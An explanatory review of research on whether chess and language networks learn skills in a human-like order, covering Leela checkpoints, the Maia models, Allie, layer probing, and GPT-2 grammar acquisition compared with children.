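### Shared discoveries and different routes

AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero found many of the same opening moves as people without copying them, probably because each game has a limited number of good openings and any learner that becomes strong enough will find some of them. This is good evidence that the task shapes what a learner eventually learns, but much weaker evidence about the order in which it learns, because a learner that found the same openings in reverse order would finish with the same list.

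The best-supported similarity between AlphaZero's training and human chess history is that sound openings came after some knowledge of what the pieces are worth. For humans, this order is a plausible assumption, but no records go back far enough to confirm it. Their openings then developed differently. AlphaZero considered several first moves at once, while people concentrated on one, and whether it adopted the Berlin defence early depended on the random seed.

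A more direct test would compare every checkpoint with human games from each period. If training repeated history, early checkpoints would best match the oldest games, and later ones would best match more recent games. The ChessBase sample is already divided by date, so the main obstacle is the shortage of games before 1800. Repeating the comparison with several seeds would also show which parts of any match were due to chance.

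Ladders show that two learners can face the same task and still learn its parts in a different order. A child can see the whole diagonal at a glance, which a network can't, but designers can remove this disadvantage. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes networks that receive information about ladders as input, along with the positions of the stones. Such a network doesn't have to discover ladders for itself, so it could learn to use them at the beginning of training instead of near the end.

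## Whether weakened engines make the moves of weaker players

In Go, ELF OpenGo's agreement with professionals' moves rose early in training and then levelled off. A stricter test compares checkpoints with players of many levels, not only professionals. If training passes through human levels, an early checkpoint should predict the moves of people of its own strength better than a strong checkpoint does. In chess, for example, a checkpoint of club strength should miss the forks that club players miss, while a strong checkpoint would find them and so predict the wrong move.

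McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, ran this test on chess engines for a practical reason. Chess sites weaken engines so that people have a chance against them, usually by limiting how far ahead the engine searches, but players had the impression that the weakened engines were no more human in style. Stopping a network's training early also weakens it. Either method gives a series of engines that can match people's results at many levels, and the researchers wanted to know whether the moves would match too.

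### Half a million positions for each rating

The human moves came from Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating is 1525. About 5 per cent of its players are rated below 1000 and 10 per cent above 2000. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg made nine test sets of 10,000 games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Both players in a game had to be in the same band. The researchers excluded the fastest games, in which each player has a minute or less. They also dropped the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and any move made with under 30 seconds left. That left about 500,000 positions per band.

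An engine's *move-matching accuracy* is the share of positions in which it picks the move that the person played. A random guess among 30 legal moves would be right about 3 per cent of the time. No engine can get close to 100 per cent, because people of the same rating choose different moves, and the same person may choose differently on another day. An engine that plays like a 1500-rated person should be more accurate on the 1500 band than on higher or lower bands.

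Equal strength isn't enough to produce such a peak. Suppose an amateur finds the best move in half of all positions. An engine that always plays the best move will match the amateur 50 per cent of the time. A weaker engine might also find the best move half the time, but independently of the amateur. Then both find it in 25 per cent of positions and both miss it in another 25 per cent. If they make the same mistake in a quarter of the positions both miss, their moves match only 31 per cent of the time, so the perfect engine is the better predictor. If the weaker engine instead found and missed the best move in the same positions as the amateur, their moves would match 62.5 per cent of the time. A weak engine can therefore predict a weak player well only if it tends to miss the best move in the same positions.

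### Stockfish with a shorter search

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg first tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each looking a different number of half-moves ahead, from 1 to 15. These versions matched between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves. Every version matched stronger players more often than weaker ones, even the one that looked only one half-move ahead. The deepest version matched 1900-rated players 5 percentage points more often than 1100-rated ones, and it was the best of the 15 overall.

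On the 1900 band, accuracy fell from 39.1 per cent at depth 1 to 35.4 at depth 5, then rose to 41.1 at depth 15. Depths 11 and 15 were almost equally accurate even though they differ a lot in strength. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020), a post by the same researchers, compares the shallow versions to ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise added.

These weakened versions differ in how far they search, not in how much they have learned, so they can't show what happens during training. They do show that an engine can become weaker without playing more like a weaker person.

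### Leela at different points in training

Leela Chess Zero gives a more direct test because it learns from self-play, as AlphaZero does. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took eight versions from one generation of Leela, ranging from networks not far from random play to very strong ones. They give the highest accuracy for five of them:

| Leela's internal rating | Human band predicted best | Accuracy on that band |
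|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| 1600 | 1100 | 31.4% |
| 2200 | 1100 | 37.1% |
| 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
| 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |

The weaker versions were most accurate at predicting the moves of the weakest players, and the strongest version was most accurate for the strongest players, as we would expect if training passed through human levels. But each version's accuracy changed little from one human band to the next, with no clear peak. The version rated 2700, from late in training, matched about 40 per cent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The earlier versions, rated 1000, 1600 and 2200, matched a smaller share in every band, so the late version predicted even 1100-rated players better than they did.

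The slightly closer match with weak players could arise without shared habits. A network that often plays bad moves will sometimes make the same bad move as a person by chance, and this will happen more often with weak players because they make more bad moves.

The ratings in the table come from matches within the Leela project and, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg warn, aren't comparable with Lichess ratings. Ratings from different pools of opponents can differ widely. Richardson (2020), in *New Neural Network From Scratch*, describes training a similar network that was rated about 2,900 in self-play but that he put at more like 2,500 against other opponents. So we can't tell which Leela version, if any, plays at the level of an 1100-rated person on Lichess. The results still count against the idea that early versions resemble weak players, because the 2700 version predicted human moves better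 than all three weaker versions in every rating band, whichever human level those three correspond to.

A short human-like period could fall between two of the eight versions, but this seems unlikely. The highest accuracy was 31 per cent for the version rated 1600 and 37 per cent for the one rated 2200, so a checkpoint between them would have to jump above 40 per cent and then drop back. Repeating the test on other training runs would be more useful than adding checkpoints, since all eight versions belong to the same generation.

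The human data have a larger gap because they include few beginners. Only about 5 per cent of Lichess players are rated below 1000, so even the 1100 band consists mostly of people who know much more than the rules. McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's early emphasis on material with that of beginners. Someone in their first week of chess might resemble an early checkpoint more closely than an 1100-rated player does, but Lichess games are a poor way to test this because new users may have already learned chess elsewhere.

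Of the versions of Leela measured, the earliest matched people's moves least often. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* reports that the weakest version, rated 800, predicted fewer than 20 per cent of the moves of 1900-rated players. Maia Chess notes that commentators had nevertheless found the early generations particularly human-like. They may have been responding to the kinds of mistakes they saw, or to an occasional familiar blunder, neither of which would necessarily raise the share of identical moves.

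### The same kind of network trained on human games

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, which uses the same kind of network as Leela but is trained on human games. They trained nine networks, each on 12 million Lichess games from one rating band. Maia's input is the current position and the last six moves by each side, and its policy picks a move without search.

| Network | Human band predicted best | Accuracy on that band |
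|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each Maia model is most accurate at predicting the moves of players near one rating, and its accuracy falls for players rated higher or lower. The lowest accuracy for any Maia model is 46 per cent, when Maia 1900 predicts the moves of 1100-rated players. That equals the highest accuracy of any Leela or Stockfish version in any rating band.

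Prediction accuracy usually peaks one band above the players whose games the network learned from. This is probably because stronger players are easier to predict in general. They play more good moves, and every type of engine predicts good moves better than bad ones.

Search complicates the comparison with Leela. When the researchers gave Maia a tree search of ten simulations, its accuracy fell by between 5 and 10 percentage points, and more simulations made little difference. They don't state how much search the Leela versions used. The best Maia was 7 points more accurate than the best Leela, so if Leela was searching, search alone might account for the gap. Maia was also given the previous moves, which raised its accuracy by about 3 points.

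However, neither search nor the previous moves can explain the peaks. The nine Maias have the same design and differ only in the games they learned from, so the games must determine which players each one predicts best. This is what we would expect if the resemblance came from imitation. According to the project's code page, CSSLab's *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, the test positions and the evaluation program are public. Other researchers could rerun the Leela versions without search to settle how much of the difference in accuracy comes from human data.

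A network can also resemble players without matching their strength. CSSLab notes that the Maia networks play better than the people they imitate, because they choose the average move of players at that rating. Suppose 40 per cent of 1100-rated players find the right move in a position, and the other 60 per cent divide evenly among six different mistakes. The right move is then the most common one, so Maia plays it every time, which can make it stronger than most 1100-rated players even if it is the best available predictor of their moves.

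Later models cover the whole range of ratings without nine separate networks. CSSLab introduced a single network in *Maia-2* (2024) and has since released Maia-3.

### Predictable mistakes and gradual change

Human errors at a given level are partly regular, so an early checkpoint could in principle have shared them. Maia Chess reports that even when a player makes a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be taken for nothing, Maia predicts the exact move about a quarter of the time. The Maia researchers had thought it possible that weak players mix good moves with random blunders, and blunder more often than strong players. If so, nobody could have predicted the blunders, and an "1100-rated style" would not exist.

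In one example, White can either push a pawn to b6, attacking the queen, or capture on a6. The push is tempting but loses most of White's advantage. The four Maia networks for ratings 1100 to 1400 predict the push, and the five for 1500 to 1900 predict the capture. This switch need not reflect a sudden change in understanding, because each prediction shows only the move that the network rates most likely. If the share of players choosing the capture rose from 48 to 52 per cent between two rating bands, the prediction would also switch.

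Across all the test positions, the networks' choice of moves changes gradually with rating. Maia 1100 picks the same move as Maia 1300 in 79 per cent of positions, as Maia 1500 in 74, as Maia 1700 in 69 and as Maia 1900 in 65. Networks 200 points apart agree in 77 to 79 per cent of positions wherever they are on the scale. If most players went through a sharp transition around 1500, we would expect less agreement across that point. These figures show no such transition between 1100 and 1900, although, like average ratings, they could hide sudden changes in individual players.

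Leela changed much more. The versions rated 1000 and 1600 chose the same move in only 44 per cent of positions, and those rated 1000 and 3200 in 28 per cent. Leela's rating scale is different, so we can't compare the change per point. But people rated 1100 and 1900 evidently share a lot of chess knowledge, including many easy moves, that a network early in training has yet to learn. For example, most amateurs will recapture after losing a piece in an exchange. An early network that often fails to recapture will differ from human players in the positions where their moves are easiest to predict.

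### Similar errors with different moves

Move-matching can miss a resemblance because it counts only identical moves. Suppose Black's bishop attacks White's knight from across the board. A person misses the threat and pushes a pawn, while an early network also leaves the knight undefended but moves a rook. Both lose the knight through the same kind of mistake, but the test records a mismatch. It also records a mismatch when the network ranked the person's move a close second. Comparing the probabilities that each checkpoint assigns to human moves would use more of the available information.

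Checking whether networks and people make mistakes in the same positions would also help. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did part of this work by training a separate network to predict whether a person was about to blunder, which they defined as making a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Given only the board, the network was right 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding information such as the players' ratings and remaining time raised its accuracy to 71.7 per cent. For positions that had come up repeatedly, another network predicted with 76.9 per cent accuracy whether more than a tenth of players would blunder.

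Some positions are reliably harder for people than others. A researcher could run early Leela versions on the same positions and count how often each version blunders. If they blundered mainly where amateurs do, that would be an important similarity to people, even if they chose different bad moves. The comparison would have to allow for positions that are hard for any weak player, for instance because only one move avoids immediate loss.

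McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg broke down move-matching by how bad the human move was. Nearly every Maia predicted human moves better than every Leela version at all levels of quality, including blunders. This makes it less likely that Leela is good at predicting human mistakes despite its poor overall results, at least when it has to predict the exact move.

### Moves from earlier layers

Researchers can also weaken a finished network by cutting its calculation short. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* does this with a 15-layer version of Leela. To get a move after the sixth layer, for example, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero and pass what remains to the network's usual policy output. This technique, which they call a logit lens, requires no further training, so it leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

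They then held a tournament between these shortened versions and the full network, without tree search. They set the rating scale using a separate Leela network with a known rating. They also entered the versions as bots on Lichess.

| Layers used | Elo in the tournament | Lichess rating in rapid games |
|---|---|---|
| None (coded input only) | 351 | 492 |
| 1 | 609 | 617 |
| 6 | 993 | 871 |
| 11 | 1082 | 1008 |
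| 12 | 1117 | 1072 |
| 13 | 1356 | 1324 |
| 14 | 1670 | 1637 |
| All 15 | 2268 | 2237 |

Strength rises quickly over the first six layers, slowly over the next five or six, and then steeply. The ratings are approximate at the lower end. On Lichess, the version with no layers was rated 817 in the fastest games, far above its 492 in rapid. The bots could also play only other bots, and few of those were weak, so the early versions met the same opponents repeatedly.

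In some positions, the network's top move changes from layer to layer in an order that resembles a chess course. In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing a knight. With no layers, the network favors queen moves, and after the first few layers it favors captures. After the tenth layer, its top move is a check that loses the queen, and after the thirteenth it is a quiet rook move. The full network gives the sacrifice a probability of 87.5 per cent. But the sacrifice was already the top move after the seventh layer, at 26.7 per cent, before other moves overtook it.

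The layers carry out successive calculations within a single decision by the finished network, so their order is not a record of its training. An early checkpoint also has all 15 layers, but each has learned little. The shortened versions also apply the policy output to the results of earlier layers, although it was trained on the result of the last one. Some of their weakness may come from this mismatch rather than from a lack of chess knowledge.

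Policy entropy is another reason not to equate a network's successive layers with stages of training. AlphaZero's policy narrowed during training, but in this Leela network the typical entropy stays roughly constant from layer to layer while the ranking of the moves changes. Its early layers therefore don't reproduce the broad policy of an early checkpoint.

The tournament measured only results, so a rating of 1082 after 11 layers also does not mean that the network plays like an 1100-rated person at that point. Researchers could give the shortened versions the same Lichess test as Maia. It would be surprising if the 11-layer version best matched the moves of players rated near 1100, because nothing in Leela's training rewards an intermediate layer for choosing human moves.

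The layers don't even add abilities in a fixed order. The full network fails some puzzles that a shortened version solves, including a few immediate checkmates, even though the shortened version may be rated hundreds of points lower. In the main puzzle set, 57 per cent of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of the puzzles that the full network solves. The later layers tend to shift the choice towards safer moves, which makes the network much stronger in ordinary games but sometimes replaces a correct combination.

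## What networks learn from human games

Maia predicts human moves most accurately for players rated near those whose games it learned from, while no version of Leela showed such a peak. Human games must therefore add something that self-play doesn't. But a network trained on them does more than copy the players. It can beat them, and a network that blunders like a novice may contain most of the information needed to avoid the blunder.

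### How imitating weak players can produce a stronger one

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the text of Lichess games. The networks learned to predict the next character of a game record such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and received neither a board nor the rules. One network trained only on games between players rated up to 1000. The limits for two others were 1300 and 1500.

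The researchers rated each network by playing it against three levels of Stockfish. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that limit. The two networks surpassed the players in their training data only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how a network picks from its predicted moves. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Near 0, it almost always plays the move it predicts is most likely.

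A short argument explains why. Suppose k players supplied the games and player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). If the players contribute equally, a perfect imitator learns the average,

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x).

When an imitator samples its moves at a temperature of 1, their average quality matches the average across the players, which can't be higher than that of the best player. Always choosing the most likely move works more like a vote among the players. As with Maia, this can produce the right move even if most players miss it, as long as they make different mistakes. But if 40 per cent find the right move and 60 per cent make the same mistake, the imitator always makes that mistake and does worse than the average player.

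Zhang, Zhu and colleagues studied 100 games played by the 1000 network and found that lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 raised its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 per cent. This fits the idea that a weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder that other players would not have made in that position.

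One proposed explanation for why the 1500 network failed to improve on its players is that their choices varied less, leaving fewer individual errors to remove. In positions that came up often enough to compare, the variety of moves did fall as the rating limit rose. But most of those positions were openings and endgames, so the comparison leaves out much of the middlegame, where many blunders happen.

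The 1000 network therefore has no single playing level. With the same weights, at a temperature of 1 it is no stronger than the players it learned from, but near 0 it reaches a rating of about 1450. Its most likely moves reflect those players as a group, and perhaps none of them plays quite that way.

### Networks that take a rating as input

The original Maia used a separate network for each of nine rating levels, so chance differences in training could look like differences between levels. CSSLab, the group that develops the Maia networks, avoided this in Maia-2 with *skill conditioning*, in which one network receives the players' ratings as an input. Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The weights are the same at every level, but each level has its own learned list of numbers that changes how the network combines the features it finds on the board.

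Maia-2's predictions change more smoothly with rating than Maia's. In 27 per cent of positions, the probability it gives the correct move rises at every step from the lowest level to the highest, compared with 1 per cent for the nine Maias. This test is strict, because a single small dip fails it. Changing the player's rating changes Maia-2's predicted move in at most 22 per cent of positions, while the Maias for 1100 and 1900 disagreed in 35 per cent. Some of that disagreement may have come from training the Maias separately, although the two figures come from different sets of positions.

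The smoothness of Maia-2's predictions isn't evidence that people improve without stages, because CSSLab designed the model to encourage consistent predictions across skill levels. Like the studies that compared masters with club players, Maia-2 also shows how groups differ, not how any one player improved. Players with the same rating may differ in ways that a single number can't capture, a possibility McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg raised when they introduced Maia.

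Two later networks predict human moves more accurately. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie, which treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a sentence. It represents a rating k as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for weak play and one for strong:

e = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500.

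A rating of 500 gives only the weak list, 3000 only the strong one, and 1750 an equal mixture. This allows the network to use what it learns from 1700-rated players when it predicts the moves of 1750-rated ones. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, use a similar mixture in Maia-3, which treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit of input. They compared the networks on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games:

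| Network | Weights | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

Maia-2 averaged 53.25 per cent on the older Maia test set. It learned from slower games than those in this comparison and receives only the current position. These differences may explain some of the gap between it and Maia-3. Monroe and colleagues found that adding up to seven earlier positions raised accuracy substantially. People evidently carry plans and habits from one move to the next, so they may play different moves in the same position depending on how they reached it.

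Allie also shows that a network can match human moves well and still play much more weakly than the people it imitates. In games against people rated around 2500, the version without search performed at a level of 2136, even though its rating input was set to match its opponents' ratings. Always playing the likeliest move, which averages away errors, gave only 2260 with the input set to 2500. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues then added a tree search that ran more simulations in positions where Allie predicted a person would think longer. This version reached 2528, while a search with the same average budget spread evenly over the moves reached 2318.

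Allie with the adaptive search was nearly 400 points stronger against these opponents, but matched only 0.2 percentage points more human moves. A few decisive moves can change results a lot without changing the average match rate much. The search improved move prediction mainly for players above 2300. These players probably calculate at critical moments, which a single pass through the network can't reproduce even after training on millions of their games.

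### Why an imitated novice still blunders

When Maia-2 is given a low rating and predicts a blunder, the rating may have kept the network from detecting the threat, or the network may have detected it but given it too little influence on the move. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, switches to the best move at some higher rating and doesn't switch back. They defined a blunder almost as the original Maia study did.

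Jiao and colleagues defined 172 yes-or-no concepts, including control of squares, threats to particular pieces, tactical patterns and pawn structure. They fitted probes to the network's activations at each of the 11 rating levels. Average accuracy was about 96 per cent, and for a typical concept it varied by only about half a percentage point from level to level. Probes fitted at one level also worked well at the others, and the information they detect was still present at low ratings.

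The researchers next tested whether that information was enough to find better moves. They kept the rest of the network fixed and retrained only its output layer, which turns the last activations into a score for each move. For each of 71 concepts, they trained a separate output layer on positions involving that concept, with the best move as the right answer at every rating. They also tried *steering*, which leaves all the weights alone and amplifies the internal features most closely associated with the relevant concept. On positions that they had not used for training, the network found the best move this often:

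| Rating input | Original Maia-2 | With steering | With a retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features gave 16.3 per cent in the lowest band, so the gain from steering depended on choosing relevant features. An output layer trained only on activations from the highest rating level still found the best move in 80.0 per cent of the lowest band's positions when applied to the low-rating activations. This suggests that the two sets of activations encode the concepts in much the same way.

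Some of this follows from how Maia-2 works. The first part of the network analyses the board before the rating has any influence, and later layers add to that analysis instead of replacing it. If information about a threat is present in that first analysis, it will probably survive at every rating. The choice of positions also makes a large recovery more likely, because the network finds the best move in all of them when the rating input is high enough.

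The retrained layers had another advantage, because each specialised in a single concept and Jiao and colleagues chose which layer to use according to the position. This amounts to a hint, and a human novice who hears that the queen is in danger will also blunder less. On positions about other concepts, the layers did worse on average than the original network in every rating band from 1200 up. The experiment therefore shows that much better moves can be recovered from the low-rating activations when something identifies the relevant concept, but it does not provide a single output layer that turns an imitated novice into an expert.

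The concepts also describe only the current board, so the results may not extend to plans several moves long or to finer judgement. CSSLab's earlier probes of Maia-2 suggest that judgement does change with the rating given as input. Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was easier to read from the network at higher ratings, whereas simple facts, such as whether the player could capture the queen, were equally easy to read at every rating.

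A network imitating a novice differs from one that has not yet learned chess. Maia-2 has trained on games by players of every level, and a low rating leads it to make poor use of what it has learned. AlphaZero's early checkpoints lacked many of the relevant features, and probes for most concepts scored poorly before about step 32,000. Retraining the output layer of an early checkpoint on Jiao and colleagues' positions would test this difference directly. If the features were missing, the checkpoint's best-move rate should stay much lower than Maia-2's.

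It isn't clear which of the two a human novice resembles more. In four-in-a-row, people improved partly by overlooking fewer features, which suggests that weak players often fail to use what they know. But someone in their first week of chess also has a lot left to learn. Maia-2 can't settle the question because, as Jiao and colleagues point out, a model can reproduce a student's mistakes without sharing the student's knowledge.

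### Higher ratings and deeper layers

Maia-3 offers a way to find out which parts of a network contribute more when it imitates stronger players. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied a version with eight layers, each containing 16 *attention heads*, which are components that combine information from different squares. He mainly used forks in which a single piece attacks the king and queen at once. The opponent must save the king and so loses the queen. The procedure was as follows:

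1. Set the rating input to 700 and record the score that the network gives the forking move.
2. Remove one attention head's contribution and measure how much the score changes. Do the same for each of the other 127 heads.
3. Average the layer numbers, weighting each by the total change m that its heads caused: C = Σ l·m_l / Σ m_l.
4. Repeat with the rating raised in steps of 100, up to 2500.

C measures how deep in the network the influential heads are on average. For example, if removing heads changes the score by 3 in layer 2 and by 1 in layer 6, C is 3. If the effect in layer 6 grows to 3 and the effect in layer 2 stays at 3, C rises to 4.

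As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, C increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. These figures come from positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating, so they don't just reflect a switch to a different move. C rose at all 18 rating steps for all four pieces, without a sudden jump, though half to three-quarters of the increase came below 1200. Litman's rating input, like Allie's, moves along a straight line between a weak and a strong setting, which makes a gradual change more likely.

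Growing confidence in good moves does not fully explain the shift, because C also rose by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for blunders in the same positions, even though these became less likely at higher ratings. A separate measure, which removes no heads and records when a fork reaches 75 per cent of its final score, showed a similar trend. One early head contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating, while two deeper heads contributed more as ratings rose, reaching 30 per cent of the total effect on knight forks. This fits Jiao and colleagues' results from Maia-2. Basic information seems to be available at low ratings too, and deeper parts of the network make more use of it at high ratings.

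Litman compares the shift to the way people plan further ahead as they gain experience. But a layer is a step in the network's calculation, not a move on the board. In his data, checkmates in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts: 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12 layers more than the best alternative move. If higher ratings led the network to look further ahead, we would expect the longer mates to shift more.

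The study has one author, and its detailed results come from one network size, although Litman says initial results from a smaller and a larger version agree. It measures only attention heads, which leaves out the other half of each layer. It also examines a finished network, so it can't show whether deeper layers learn their part later in training.

### When skills appear during imitation training

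Imitation networks can learn the rules of chess from games alone. According to Litman, Adam Karvonen showed in 2024 that a language model trained only on lists of moves represents the board and uses that representation in its calculations. Allie's top-ranked move was legal in effectively all positions from human games, and in 96.6 per cent of check positions taken from games of random moves. These tests were done on trained networks, so they don't show the order in which the networks learned these things.

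Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, followed one chess skill through training. The skill, which they call king safety, is answering a check with a move that ends it. About 7 per cent of positions in their Lichess games require this. It is much simpler than the judgement of attacks that McGrath and colleagues tested in AlphaZero.

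For some of these positions, they withheld the training signal, so the network still read the reply as part of the game but did not adjust its weights to predict it. They measured the skill as the probability of legal replies divided by the combined probability of legal replies and moves that leave the king in danger. To account for general progress, they compared networks with the same *background loss*, the prediction error on all other positions.

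When a small network was trained with the signal in only 10 per cent of the check positions, its background loss had to fall by a further 0.40 nats (a unit of prediction error) before the skill reached 0.70. Removing the signal from the same number of random positions caused no delay. The delay changed little across networks with 9.7 million to 3 billion weights. How often a skill comes up in the data therefore affects when a network learns it, independently of its difficulty.

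Marosi and Antal could predict the effect with a simple formula. If the network keeps a fraction f of the examples, the odds of a legal reply fall to

(f + τ) / (1 + τ)

times those of a network that keeps them all. Here τ is the contribution of all the other positions, relative to that of the skill's own examples. Suppose a fully trained network gives legal replies 90 per cent of the probability, or odds of 9 to 1. With f = 0.1 and τ = 0.15, a typical value early on, the odds fall to about 2 to 1, or 66 per cent. Late in training τ is nearer 0.015, and a network that would otherwise reach 90 per cent gets only to about 50. Other positions still help, but they become a less adequate substitute for the missing examples as training continues.

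A network with 64 million weights that never received the signal put 48 per cent of its probability on moves that would have been legal without the check. Yet it was surprisingly good at choosing among the legal replies. In positions with at least two, its highest-rated legal reply matched the person's move 64 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for a fully trained network and 30 per cent by chance. Networks trained only on games without checks did almost as well when first given a position with one.

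Such a network learns a lot about which reply is good before it learns that a reply is compulsory. Human beginners normally learn the rule first, because someone explains it before their first game. The network's order of learning comes from an artificial set of training data, but it shows that when a network must infer both rules and judgement from examples, it doesn't have to learn the rules first.

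When the researchers restored the missing signal late in training, the networks learned the rule with less than 1 per cent of the data that a new network needed, or between 3 and 7.5 per cent counting the steps that prepared them for the change. A scrambled version of the rule, which was just as hard for a new network to learn, took them between 2.4 and 16 times as much data as the real one. The earlier training had therefore prepared the networks for this skill in particular, rather than only making them faster at learning in general.

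This suggests that a stage could arise when a network slowly develops what a skill requires, then acquires the skill quickly once suitable examples become common. In self-play, examples of well-organised attacks should become common only after the program has learned to attack, so AlphaZero's rapid changes could have happened this way. Marosi and Antal didn't study self-play, and nobody has shown that this process explains the timing of AlphaZero's changes.

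Networks that had never learned the rule needed between 5 and 20 times as much data to reach the target as networks that had learned it and then lost it through further training, even when both started with the same probability of legal replies. Two networks can therefore perform equally badly on a skill while one is much closer to mastering it. A network imitating a novice may differ from an early checkpoint in a similar way, though giving Maia-2 a low rating changes its input and not its weights.

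### Human features with and without human games

Many features of human chess appear without human data, while others depend on information that self-play doesn't contain:

| Feature | Does it arise in self-play? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly conventional piece values | Yes | AlphaZero's value |
| Giving weight to material before king safety | Yes | AlphaZero's checkpoints |
| Standard opening moves | Yes | AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero |
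| Looking further ahead with practice | Yes | AlphaZero-type networks for four-in-a-row |
| Moves typical of one rating level | Not in the versions of Leela tested | Maia's peaks in accuracy |
| Blunders that many players share | Some may, but Leela predicts them less well | Maia's prediction of mistakes |
| Human thinking times and decisions to resign | No human examples to learn from | Allie's predictions |
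| Changing a move because of the opponent's rating | No ratings to learn from | Maia-2's predictions |

Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with people's actual times, and it resigned in 86 per cent of the positions where the person did. The rules of chess don't determine these habits, so although a self-play program can be made to pause or resign, there is no reason to expect it to do so at the same moments as people. Changing the opponent's rating had a smaller effect, altering at most 6 per cent of Maia-2's predicted moves.

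Networks trained without human games mostly learn what makes a move good, which any strong player has to learn. Training on human games also teaches them the mistakes people typically make and habits that have little to do with winning. This suggests that imitation causes the close resemblance to human play at a given rating. It does not show that a network trained by imitation passes through the same stages as one trained by self-play, or as a person.

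Neither Monroe and colleagues nor Marosi and Antal compare the two training routes checkpoint by checkpoint. Monroe and colleagues came close by training the same type of network on human games and on games Leela had played against itself. But they used only those of Leela's games played after its strength had levelled off, and reported the results of the finished networks. Their network was therefore trained on strong games from the beginning, whereas a program that learns by self-play starts with nearly random ones.

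Researchers could test whether networks learn skills in a human-like order because they imitate people. They could train one network on human games, another on a fixed collection of strong self-play games, and a third by self-play from scratch, then run the same tests on checkpoints of equal strength. If only the network trained on human games learned skills in the order that people do, the order would come from imitating people. If the first two networks shared an order that the third lacked, that order would depend more on having strong games from the start than on who played them.

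## Comparisons with child development in language, vision and physical reasoning

Nobody has recorded the order in which individual chess players acquire their skills, and the adults who learned four-in-a-row had already played similar games. Psychologists have much better records for children. They know roughly when children start to use many particular words and sentence types, and at what age infants notice that a badly stacked block should fall. If networks generally learn in the same order as people, they should do so in these areas too.

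Language models learn to imitate human writing by predicting it. Most of that writing comes from adults and shows how they use language, not the order in which they learned it. If a model learned in a childlike order, the likelier reason would be that some words and sentences are simpler or more common than others.

### The order of grammatical skills

Children usually produce simple sentences such as "The boy sang" at about 12 months, questions at about 30 months, and sentences with another clause inside them, such as "The boy that I saw sang", at about 42 months. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) tested whether language models learn these structures in the same order.

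The human data came from an earlier study in which Naama Friedmann and colleagues recorded 54 Hebrew-speaking children, aged between 18 months and nearly six years, talking at home. The samples averaged 151 utterances, and the researchers counted a child as having learned a type of sentence if it appeared in that child's sample.

Evanson and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on Wikipedia articles 48 times, each time with a different random seed. Every 100 training steps, they gave the models 96 tests made up of pairs of sentences, one correct and one not. A model got a pair right if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The researchers counted a skill as learned at the step when the model reached 90 per cent of its final accuracy on that test. On the 64 tests where every model ended above chance, the models learned the skills in a similar order, with an average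 correlation of 0.74 between seeds.

Only three tests had a counterpart in the children's data. They measured whether a model made the verb agree with its subject in simple sentences, in questions and in sentences with relative clauses. In 46 of the 48 models, these skills appeared in the same order as in children.

Evanson and colleagues put the probability of all 46 models matching the children's order by chance at about 10⁻³⁶. They treated the models as independent trials, each with six equally likely orders for the three skills. But the models had the same design and training text, so they would tend to agree with one another whether or not they agreed with children. The 46 matches show that the models reliably learn the skills in the same order, but they are closer to a single comparison with children, which would match by chance one time in six.

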